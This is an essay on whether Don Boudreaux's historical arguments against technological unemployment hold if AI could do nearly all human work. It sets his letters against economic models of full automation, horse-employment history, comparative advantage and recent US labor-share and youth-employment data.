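# Does Don Boudreaux's historical analogy hold if AI can do nearly all human work?

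## What Boudreaux argues about machines and jobs

Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work people used to do. People have feared it at least since the Luddites, English weavers who destroyed textile machinery in 1811, and the fear returned with electricity, computers and now artificial intelligence. In a passage from almost a century ago that Thomas Beck quotes in The Washington Times (2026), John Maynard Keynes describes people finding ways to economize on labor faster than they find new uses for it. So far, the new uses have kept up over the long run. Economists disagree about whether they would keep up if AI could do nearly everything a person can do.

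Don Boudreaux is confident that people would still have jobs even if AI could do nearly all human work. He is a professor of economics at George Mason University and holds a chair for the study of free market capitalism at its Mercatus Center. On his blog, Cafe Hayek, he posts the letters he sends to newspapers and readers, some of which have been about robots for more than ten years. Other economists, including Anton Korinek, think the past is a poor guide to full substitution, the case in which AI and robots can do every, or nearly every, paid task at least as well as people, including tasks that nobody has invented yet.

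Boudreaux attributes much of the fear to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Economists well to his left agree that this is a mistake. Paul Krugman, in a column excerpted in The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?*, points out that American output per worker is more than four times what it was in 1952. A quarter of the 1952 workforce could now produce what the whole country produced then, yet employment has tripled. So the amount of work is not fixed, but that leaves open whether people or machines will do the extra work.

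The answer depends partly on whether a machine is a substitute that does a worker's job in their place or a complement that makes their work more valuable. A tractor is a substitute for the man with the scythe and a complement to the man who drives it. A machine can also move from one role to the other as it gets cheaper. Boudreaux's George Mason colleague Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, built a model in which this happens to computers. While computers are expensive, firms use them only for the few tasks where they far outdo people, and wages rise. As computers become cheap, they take over tasks where their advantage is slight, until they replace workers completely and wages fall.

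Boudreaux makes four arguments against the fear of lasting unemployment. He often puts two or three of them in one short letter, which makes them easy to confuse, but some could be wrong even if the others are right.

### The argument from history

Boudreaux makes the argument most fully in *Robots Are Nothing New* (2015). A reader had warned him of a coming "tsunami of displaced workers", and Boudreaux replied that the displacement had already happened. In 1800, 75 percent of American jobs were on farms. Today the figure is below 1.5 percent. He says "robots" now do the rest of the farm work, and he counts tractors, fertilizers, pesticides, refrigeration, better packaging, railroads and trucks as robots. He takes this broad use of the word from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who applies it even to wheels, buckets and hoes. When the invention of such devices sped up about 200 years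 ago, living standards rose enormously and joblessness did not increase over the long run.

In a letter to the Washington Post, Boudreaux (2017) argues that history went this way because labor-saving techniques free workers and other resources, which entrepreneurs then hire for activities that used to be too costly to attempt. He writes that this would happen even if firms threw their extra profits into incinerators instead of spending them, because the freed workers would still be available for someone else to hire.

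Boudreaux's premises are that labor-saving tools have never caused lasting unemployment and that robots and AI are more tools of the same sort. He concludes that robots and AI will not cause lasting unemployment either.

Few of Boudreaux's critics dispute the long-run record, but his premise about the present is much less secure. He supports it mainly by using the word "robot" very broadly. A bag of ammonium nitrate and a delivery drone may well have the same economic effect, as he claims, since each lets fewer people produce the same output. But nothing on his list could do the jobs that farm workers moved into. Tractors replaced people in the fields, for example, but could not do the work in tractor factories or in the offices that came later. The record therefore contains no case of machines fully substituting for people, so his argument applies to human-like machines only if there is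 some further reason to class them with buckets and ploughs.

### The argument from scarce labor

Cafe Hayek's *The Economic Logic of Robots* (2016) opens with an e-mail from the economist George Selgin, which Boudreaux endorses: "Exactly so." Selgin objects to economists who treat technology as if it had a mind of its own. He argues that inventors and firms save on whatever is scarce and costly, so it makes no sense that they would keep saving labor until it was superabundant. Where machines and unemployment do appear together, he blames both on minimum wage laws and similar rules that hold pay above the level at which everyone who wants work can find it.

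Boudreaux adds that inventive effort is scarce. Someone working on one problem cannot work on another at the same time, and materials used to build a robot for one task cannot be used to build a robot for a different task. He thinks that when a robot displaces workers, this is almost always a late stage of a process that began when those workers became hard to find.

Set out in order, the argument runs:

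1. Firms adopt labor-saving machines mainly because the cost of labor has risen.
2. In a free market, a rise in the cost of labor means that workers' opportunities have grown relative to the number of workers.
3. So labor-saving machines are a result of scarce labor and not a cause of superabundant labor.

This argument rests on price theory and very little on history. If its premises held for human-like machines, its conclusion would too. The weak point is his claim about why firms adopt machines. A firm buys a machine when it is cheaper than the worker, which can happen because the worker has become more expensive or because the machine has become cheaper. In Hanson's model, firms adopt machines because computer prices fall, with no shortage of workers. Boudreaux's wording allows for this, since he calls more expensive labor the "principal" motive and not the only one, but this is the case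 that worries people about AI. His point about scarce inventive effort also seems weaker for a general-purpose machine. If one AI system can do both of his tasks, the effort of developing it for one has largely covered the other.

### The added-workers argument

In *Robots Substitute for Jobs, Not Human Creativity*, Boudreaux (April 2017) replied to a reader who found robots frightening because they were becoming more human-like. He asked what could be more human-like than humans. The American workforce had grown from 62 million people in 1950 to 160 million, and he argued that if human-like workers displaced existing ones, this growth should have driven unemployment "sky-high". Instead, unemployment had fallen from 5.3 percent to 4.5 percent over the same period, while the share of adults in the labor force had risen from 59.2 percent to 63.0 percent.

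1. A human-like robot threatens other people's jobs no more than one additional human worker does.
2. The number of human workers has grown enormously without any lasting rise in unemployment.
3. So human-like robots will not cause a lasting rise in unemployment.

This is a cleverer use of history than the list of farm tools, because the evidence is the growth of the workforce rather than old machines. The objection that no past tool was like a person does not apply here, since the comparison looks better the more human-like the robot is. The argument depends on whether a robot that can do a person's work also resembles a person in the other ways that matter for jobs. Critics who compare human workers to the horses that engines replaced deny that it does.

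David Henderson (2017), another free-market economist, made the same case a few months later, using the rise in working women instead of population growth. By his figures, 43.8 million men and 18.4 million women had jobs in 1950. By 2015, 78.0 million women did, and the number of men had almost doubled, to 84.4 million. Readers replied that the American population had also doubled. One added that the share of men aged 25 to 54 in the labor force had dropped from 98 to 88 percent between 1954 and 2015. This means the overall rise in Boudreaux's participation figures came from women taking paid work, while men's participation fell. The drop among men does not show that women or machines pushed them out. Boudreaux's main observation, that unemployment did not climb as the workforce grew, still holds.

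In the April 2017 letter, Boudreaux also concedes that there are significant differences between humans and robots: "Differences there certainly are, some of which might indeed justify your anxiety." He does not name them, and moves on to the lump-of-labor fallacy and his belief that the number of tasks people can profitably do for each other is "practically unlimited". But the concession is relevant to his premise that a robot is no more of a threat than an extra worker. If some difference between the two could justify anxiety, the history of the human workforce cannot show whether that premise is true until someone identifies the relevant differences and how much they matter.

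His later letters do not return to it. When he put the July 2017 letter to the Post on his blog, he asked the added-workers question again in a note below his signature, without any qualification. In May 2018, in *R.I.*, Boudreaux applied the argument to intelligence, in answer to an essay by the physicist Stephen Hawking on the jobs that AI would destroy. The initials appear to stand for "real intelligence", and each newborn baby adds a little to the world's stock of it. Boudreaux writes that this stock grew by 280 percent during Hawking's 76 years of life, while jobs multiplied and average real wages rose. The percentage looks too high if he is counting people. On the usual estimates, the world's population rose by roughly 230 percent, from about 2.3 billion in 1942, when Hawking was born, to about 7.6 billion in 2018. A rise of 280 percent would have to start from 2 billion, a level the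 world passed in the late 1920s. The argument would work as well with the lower number. His tone has changed since the year before, and he now sees "absolutely no reason to worry".

In *I'm Still Not the Least Worried About AI Causing Lasting Unemployment* (December 2019), Boudreaux replied to an economics student who had asked about robots that come "closer and closer to human". He gave the argument from history, Selgin's point and the added-workers argument, and said that every person who joins the labor force is like a robot engineered to have all of a human worker's dexterity, flexibility and intelligence. Boudreaux was therefore considering something close to full substitution, at least by robots that match people but do not surpass them. He did not mention the differences he had allowed for in 2017.

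### The argument from unmet wants

In his letters of 2025 and 2026, Boudreaux relies mostly on a different idea. In *If ONLY An Earthly Heaven Were On the Horizon*, from August 2025, he responds to a newspaper reader who worried that AI would produce a huge quantity of goods but leave too few people with the income to buy them. Boudreaux argues that if AI does produce that much, the price of everything will fall to zero and nobody will need an income, but that if scarcity remains, as he is sure it will, people will still have unsatisfied desires and entrepreneurs will employ workers to satisfy them.

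1. Jobs exist because people will pay to have their wants met.
2. AI will never satisfy every human want.
3. Wherever wants remain unmet, entrepreneurs who are free to do so will hire people to meet them.
4. So AI will never put an end to jobs.

This argument hardly depends on history. Boudreaux remarks in passing that desires have always led to hiring in free societies, but he means the argument to hold for any machine short of a miracle, however human-like or superhuman. It is the only one of the four arguments that addresses full substitution without first comparing AI to something that has already happened.

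The premise about hiring deserves the closest attention, and Boudreaux's wording of it changes. In August 2025, he held that any unmet desire is enough to create work for people. Two months later, Boudreaux (2025) wrote in *Let’s Worry About Heaven On Earth When That Prospect Is Closer* that unless AI becomes "godlike", people will have demands that they can meet "only by cooperating commercially with other humans". In February 2026, in *Unfortunately, AI Won’t Cause Massive “Unemployment”*, he tied the demand for human labor to wants that AI, machines and other nonhuman processes "cannot fully satisfy".

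The later versions are easier to defend, but "cannot fully satisfy" could mean either that there will never be enough machines to go round or that people will insist on a human being for some services. If the only problem is a shortage of machines, an entrepreneur might build another one and hire no one. A want that only a person can meet does guarantee work for a person, but Boudreaux does not say which wants are of that sort or how many people they would employ. His conclusion is also only about whether jobs exist, and the letters about unmet wants contain no claim about what the remaining jobs would pay. The 2018 letter mentions rising wages and the 2015 letter mentions rising living standards, but both as facts about the past.

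### Which objections he has answered

Boudreaux has given a good answer to the claim that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. He has also used the added-workers argument to reply to people who fear robots because they resemble humans. In the letters discussed here, he does not mention the horse comparison, Korinek or Hanson's model, though he blogs often and may have addressed any of them elsewhere. Some writers who share his optimism have addressed the horse comparison directly, as in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*.

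Boudreaux did once come close to the harder question. Under Henderson's 2017 post, a reader with the pen name Market Fiscalist asked about robots that can produce everything, including other robots. Might the owners of capital then stop hiring people and leave everyone else at subsistence, and which economic law rules that out? The question challenges Henderson's central claim that work is unlimited and "What's limited is the number of humans", because robots that build robots would remove that limit. Boudreaux joined the discussion the next morning, but to answer someone else, who doubted that pay follows productivity. He replied that the link is tight in theory and in practice, provided that workers can change jobs and bargain freely. His silence on the robot question proves little, since nobody answers every comment on a blog. But his reply doesn't settle that question, because if pay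 follows productivity, it would depend on what a person's work is worth beside such robots.

There is even less to read into Boudreaux's silence on the best-known recent statement of the opposing view, because all of his letters described above predate it. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), released on July 13, Korinek and three other organizers, joined by sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In August, Mani Basharzad published a free-market reply, *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), in which he noted that the signatories included Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both colleagues of Boudreaux's at George Mason. Basharzad's main complaint is that the predicted upheaval has not appeared in productivity and employment statistics. Someone who thinks full substitution is still to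 come could accept all of that argument, since it concerns only the present.

Boudreaux comes closest to answering the question of full substitution in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (June 2026), where he shares, with evident sympathy, a passage by the economist Pierre Lemieux. Lemieux writes that if robots produced all the goods and services anyone wanted, scarcity would be over, and that would be a blessing. If scarcity persisted only for people without jobs or income, he argues, they would have every reason to trade with one another, as an unemployed gardener and an unemployed butcher could do much as gardeners and butchers do now. This is a substantive reply to the fear that people would have nothing to do, but Lemieux does not discuss how well the two would live, or how they would pay for the garden and the cattle if the owners of the robots wanted the same land.

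## Why economists such as Korinek think full substitution would be different

Boudreaux and Korinek could agree on why past automation made workers richer. Most production needs many tasks done together. When machines take over some of them, the tasks left to people limit how much can be produced, so employers pay more to get them done.

Suppose ten workers do ten tasks, one each, and every unit of output requires all ten tasks. Machines then take over five tasks at almost no cost. The workers can move to the other five, so output and pay both double. Once machines do nine tasks, all ten workers do the last one and earn ten times what they earned at the start. But once a machine can do the tenth task too, nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

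So pay can be at its highest just before it falls. Three well-known models formalize this idea. In all three, the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital and land, shrinks towards zero once machines can do everything. The models differ on what happens to wages, which matter more to people who live on them.

### Hanson's model

David Ricardo saw in 1821 that machines able to replace workers could have dramatic effects on wages. Since then machines have mostly raised wages, and Hanson wanted a model in which they could replace workers and also raise wages. His model ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Firms give computers the jobs where that advantage is smallest, up to some border, and people keep the rest. Each job also makes the others more valuable, so a computer that replaces one worker helps all the workers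 beyond the border.

Falling computer prices move the border, so wages in this model rise at first and can fall later. If people's advantage in the last few jobs has a ceiling, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumes halve every two years. Wages can keep rising if that advantage grows without limit, or if the owners of capital care enough about being served by a human.

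With what he calls conservative numbers, annual growth in world output rises from 4.3 percent to 45 percent. The changeover can also be quick. In one example, the share of job types done by computers rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

The wages Hanson describes could end up below subsistence, the pay a person needs to buy food, housing and other necessities. People need not be poor as a result, because their income could still rise quickly if they kept a constant fraction of the capital. Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, reports in *What the Future Holds* that he and Hanson reached "near-complete agreement" on a future in which humans consume well above subsistence while the far more numerous machines earn only subsistence. He adds that Hanson expects both human and robot wages to fall to that level. Boudreaux's free-market colleagues therefore do not all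 share his optimism about machines, even if they all expect people to be rich.

The model assumes that wages are competitive and that firms can build machines as fast as they want. It also leaves out new kinds of jobs, as Hanson admits. That is a serious gap in any reply to Boudreaux, because his main point is that entrepreneurs keep finding new work for people.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They account for new jobs by breaking work into much smaller tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' expressions and many other small tasks. They assume that the full list of such tasks across all work never changes and that a new job only combines old tasks in a new way. Prompt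 engineering is a new job, but people were drafting requests, reading the results and deciding whether to try again long before it existed.

If that is right, a machine that could do every small task could do new jobs as soon as anyone thought of them. The assumption may be wrong, because a system might be able to do each part of a job and still fail to combine them. Korinek and Suh would presumably count combining them as another task.

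They then rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. The frontier of what machines can do moves up this ranking at a steady exponential rate. Below the frontier, one unit of capital does as much as one worker, and above it only people can do the work. Workers stay scarce, and earn more than machines, as long as

share of tasks automated < K / (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital and L the number of workers. With ten units of capital per worker, the limit is ten elevenths, or about 91 percent. In their example with those numbers, wages climb steeply until machines can do a little over 80 percent of tasks. They then drop by about 85 percent by the time the limit arrives, although people are still the only ones who can do the last 9 percent of tasks.

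Savings can delay this, because investing in more capital raises K and therefore the limit. Wages then depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit on difficulty; machines take 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output at 2 percent a year |
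| Baseline AGI | Limited difficulty; machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Limited difficulty; machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take many tasks quickly, but an endless supply of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

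Even with an endless supply of hard tasks, wages keep rising under the parameters that Korinek and Suh list only if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate in their business-as-usual case is 1 percent. If the difficulty of tasks has an upper limit, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh think such a limit may well exist because the human brain's computing power is finite.

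In the two AGI scenarios, both wages and the labor share fall. The listed parameters imply that wages drop from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, so workers lose nearly two thirds of their pay in an economy that ends up growing by 18 percent a year.

Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. The first extension adds a fixed factor, an input such as land whose supply cannot expand much at any price. Wages then eventually fall even under business as usual, peaking after about ten years in the simulation. This does not match the last two centuries, when land was also fixed but wages rose, probably because the simulation leaves out general technical progress. The second extension adds such progress by letting machines do research, and wages then start rising again even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not combine them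 in one model, so their work leaves the long-run level of wages open, while their prediction of a falling labor share is firmer.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He is an economist at Yale and also sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, including physical work and work that seems to need a human touch. He also assumes that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

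He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment may be supplementary. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to justify using compute on it.

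In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the compute in machines, H is all human work measured by the compute needed to replicate it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A times the compute that their work saves. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes compute that could otherwise produce $30 of goods, that person earns $30 an hour. Workers' share of income is H / (Q + H), which goes to zero as Q grows. On the estimates Restrepo cites, all human brains together perform at most about 10²⁸ operations per second, while computers might one day reach 10⁵⁴.

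Yet total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a small group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, work as people used to and produce more than they currently earn. That would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already arranges work so that no such move can raise it. This formalizes the argument from Pierre Lemieux that Boudreaux shared, in which an unemployed gardener and an unemployed butcher go on trading with each other.

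Restrepo also says the argument fails if compute and human skill are not the only scarce resources. If the zone needs land or energy, it has to bid against the AGI economy for them, and wages could fall. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and even land. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise. However, workers who own no land would not receive those rents, so they could still be worse off.

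The guarantee is also limited, because the proof compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute at all. Workers who already earn more because of computers could lose some of that gain. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Korinek and Suh. In their basic model, full automation returns wages to what they would be if machines did nothing. Both results are about workers as a group, but in Restrepo's model the pay of people with a particular skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

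Critics have questioned both premises. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labor keeps a positive share of income if some essential physical tasks cost too much to automate. That is a good reason to doubt that full substitution will happen, but it does not change what would follow if it did. According to a 2026 free-market essay on Econlib, compute will stay scarce because chips are close to the atomic limit, with room for only about a 140-fold gain in density. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, so the gain in transistors per unit of area could be closer to its square, about 20,000-fold, and firms can also build more chips.

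Wages could even grow quickly while the labor share vanishes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post, describes an economy that can produce everything without people but where human work still differs slightly from machine work. More machines then make each worker more valuable, although workers' share of the total stays small. The models' predictions therefore differ much more on pay than on the labor share, and none of the models predicts that people would be unable to find any work.

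### What two centuries of good outcomes can settle

Boudreaux expects people to prosper even if machines can do everything, while Korinek expects wages to collapse in that case unless something else supports them. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for a long time before collapsing, as long as machines do few enough of the tasks and investment keeps up with automation. They say the scarce-labor phase of their model describes the past 200 years, so the rise in wages over that period fits both views.

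In the example with ten units of capital per worker, someone looking back when machines could do 80 percent of tasks would see that wages had risen to more than six times their starting level without ever falling. They would also see that many people had wrongly predicted disaster. But they couldn't infer from either fact what would happen next. The historical record also provides no support for Korinek's prediction, because other models fit it equally well.

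The historical record is still strong evidence that ordinary, partial automation doesn't cause lasting unemployment. Each wave of machines so far has left plenty for people to do, which is some reason to think the supply of hard-to-automate tasks is large. The record is also a reason to be wary of forecast dates. Hanson's paper cites his own projection that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, with a wide margin of error, but world output still grows by only a few percent a year. This evidence bears on whether and when full substitution will come, but hardly at all on what would happen to wages if it did.

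### American jobs and pay in 2026

There is no sign yet of mass unemployment. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that the American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. But employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones, and Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3 percent, less than inflation. A low unemployment rate can hide displacement if people stop looking for work, but a bank economist quoted by Carbonaro attributes the slow job growth to an aging workforce and lower immigration.

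The clearest sign that AI may have affected employment is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier.

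Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

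*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the labor share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Most of the decline came before generative AI. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, as the Main Street Independent (2026) reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*.

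A falling labor share is at least the right thing to watch for, because in Korinek and Suh's model the share starts to fall before wages do if the capital stock stays the same. But the share also drifts down slightly in their business-as-usual scenario, where wages rise forever. Boudreaux and Korinek could both accept all these figures, because they come from an economy in which AI still does only part of the work.

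### When full substitution might arrive

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of the job he held there as a junior economist in the 1990s, though not tasks such as finding Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after a spill. He does not think AI could do the chair's job, which consists largely of meetings, briefings and testimony, and he describes the result as "not complete automation".

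His example also shows a limit to the optimistic argument about bottlenecks. In the past, the work left over after automation became more valuable, but that helps a worker only if they can do it and not too many others can. Korinek and Suh find the same in a version of their model with unequal skills, where a shrinking group of workers earns more and more while everyone else's pay collapses.

Korinek and Suh take their timeline from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. Full substitution could take longer, since it also requires robots that are good enough and cheap enough to do the physical work.

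## Whether human-like machines resemble added workers or the engines that replaced horses

The number of American horses grew for eighty years, as the number of American workers did, even though railroads and the telegraph took over some of the horses' work. There were 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. That figure comes from a different series, which includes mules and leaves out animals kept off farms, but other counts also show declines of 85 to 88 percent from the peak.

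In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that the role of people in production was "bound to diminish" as the role of horses had. Leontief compared machines to the engines that replaced horses, whereas Boudreaux compares a human-like machine to one more worker.

### Why the horses' record misled people

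*Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes several false alarms that came while demand for horses was still strong. A horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, so when England built canals, some people expected it to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport meant more goods to move, and overall demand for horses held up. Steam railways then wiped out the coaches that competed with them directly. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

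The internal combustion engine ended this because it could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. The change still took decades. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers they would always need some horses for light work, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, argued in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) that the usual reassurance about displaced workers applies equally well to horses. Economists usually argue that new machines lower prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates work for whoever the machines displaced. By the same reasoning, anyone who worried about horses in 1900 could have been told, with good evidence, that there is no fixed amount of horse work.

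He also explains why people did better than horses. Every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed something to control it, and human brains were by far the best controllers available, so people whose muscles were no longer needed could run the machines. Horses had no comparable work to move into. If AI can also control the machines, people lose the advantage that protected them.

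The history of horses shows that a long good record can end, and that no general law about cheaper goods prevents this. It is weaker evidence that people will be replaced as horses were. Leontief's forecast has done badly so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has mostly been well below that since.

### Why added workers did so little harm

The workforce growth that Boudreaux (2017) cites works out at about 1.4 percent a year. Whether robots would be equally harmless depends on why those workers were. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

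Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

Here L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and a and b set how much each input matters. In a competitive market, the wage is the output that one more worker adds, or a × Y / L. If a is two thirds and b one third, a common textbook choice, a tenfold increase in workers with no added capital would cut the wage by 54 percent. If capital also grew tenfold, the wage would return to its original level.

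A fixed factor such as land makes this harder. If a and b add up to 0.9, with land accounting for the rest, a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital would halve the wage unless technology improved.

So added workers did no lasting damage because capital and technology kept up with them. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives the same explanation, although he is as hopeful about jobs as Boudreaux. Capital and technology have not always kept up. Barnett points out that for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, a growing population had to share limited farmland, and wages kept falling back to subsistence. When Boudreaux says that the workforce has grown hugely "over the past few centuries" without lasting unemployment, he is describing the exceptional period. Unemployment is also the wrong measure, because in Barnett's formula everyone can have a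 job and still be paid almost nothing.

### How machines differ from added workers

AI can multiply much faster than people. According to a November 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A workforce growing 1.4 percent a year would take about 110 years to grow that much. According to another estimate, on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. These agents do not yet match human workers. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks in November, none met its standard for employees.

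Robots are a different matter, because someone has to build each one. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even if demand soared at the end of 2027 because robots could do most manual work, they consider only 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, with 5 to 10 million plausible. The main obstacles are the time needed to build factories and the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. By comparison, the American workforce alone grew by about 1.5 million people a year between 1950 and 2017. Boudreaux's comparison could therefore remain reasonable for physical work into the 2030s, unless robots start building robots in large numbers, which the estimate leaves out.

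Machines can also work for less than people can live on. Human wages can't stay below subsistence indefinitely, because workers eventually starve or have fewer children, and the resulting shortage of workers raises wages again. A machine needs only energy and upkeep, and the cost of using machines to do a given job can keep falling. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five AI benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. Benchmarks are easier than jobs, but even a 5-fold annual decline is far faster than any human labor market has undergone.

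A new worker also earns a wage and spends it, which creates work for others. A robot's earnings go to its owner, who may well spend them on land and more robots. Boudreaux's incinerator argument is a good reply to the fear that demand will run out, but it doesn't address who gets paid.

### What industrial robots did to their neighbors

In *From Immigrants to Robots*, Borjas and Freeman (2019) compared robots with added workers, much as Boudreaux does, but used data on the robots that existed at the time. They combined data on shipments of industrial robots to American industries from 1996 to 2016 with survey records on 19.5 million workers from 2004 to 2016. They then compared what happened when an industry gained robots with what happened when it gained immigrants.

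Firms may buy robots because wages are rising, which would hide any damage the robots do. Borjas and Freeman therefore used robot shipments to the same industries in Japan and Germany to isolate the part of the increase in American robot shipments that came from better technology. For a similar reason, they predicted where immigrants would work from where people from the same countries had settled by 1970.

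They found that adding one robot to an industry cut employment and pay there by about as much as adding two to three workers would. For some groups, such as less educated workers, the effect was equal to adding three to four. College graduates' pay rose in industries that added robots, so the robots seem to have complemented them.

This counts against Boudreaux's premise that a robot is no more a threat than one extra worker, but he could repair it by counting each robot as three people. The study cannot rule that out, because Borjas and Freeman assume from the start that robots act like extra workers and estimate only how many workers each robot equals. The study also leaves out what happened to people who moved to other industries, and Boudreaux's whole case is that they find work there. About 90 percent of the robots went to manufacturing, and the data include no software. Borjas and Freeman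 say there were too few robots in those years to affect the national labor market much, but that continued exponential growth could change this.

### Comparative advantage and the price of food

The most common free-market reply is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than other producers would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than a machine at every task. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* traces the idea to David Ricardo in 1817 and calls it one of the most powerful results in economics.

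The economist Noah Smith applies comparative advantage to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. If there isn't enough computing power for both jobs, the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient.

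Smith's conclusion is more modest than his title. He says good jobs are possible in such a world but depend on some limit that applies to AI and not to people, such as a shortage of computing power. If computing power in his example rented for $500 an hour, the patient could hire the AI, and the human doctor could charge at most $100.

A simpler example shows how much comparative advantage guarantees. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in an hour, and anyone can hire any amount of AI for c dollars an hour. A person can make one unit of either in an hour. The AI gives up ten units of A for every unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person should make B.

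The AI charges c/10 for a unit of B, and nobody will pay a person more, so the person earns at most c/10 an hour. A unit of A costs c/100, so that pay buys ten units of A however cheap the AI gets. This is a gain from trade, because it is ten times what the person could make alone. But suppose a day's food costs $5 because land is scarce, and that this price does not fall with the price of AI.

| | AI costs $10 an hour | AI costs $1 an hour |
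|---|---|---|
| Highest hourly pay for a person | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Units of A that an hour's pay buys | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of work for a day's food | 5 | 50 |

In the second case, the person still has a comparative advantage and a job but cannot afford food. If machines could also make food without scarce land, its price would fall with c and the person could afford it. The danger therefore comes from goods that machines cannot make cheaply.

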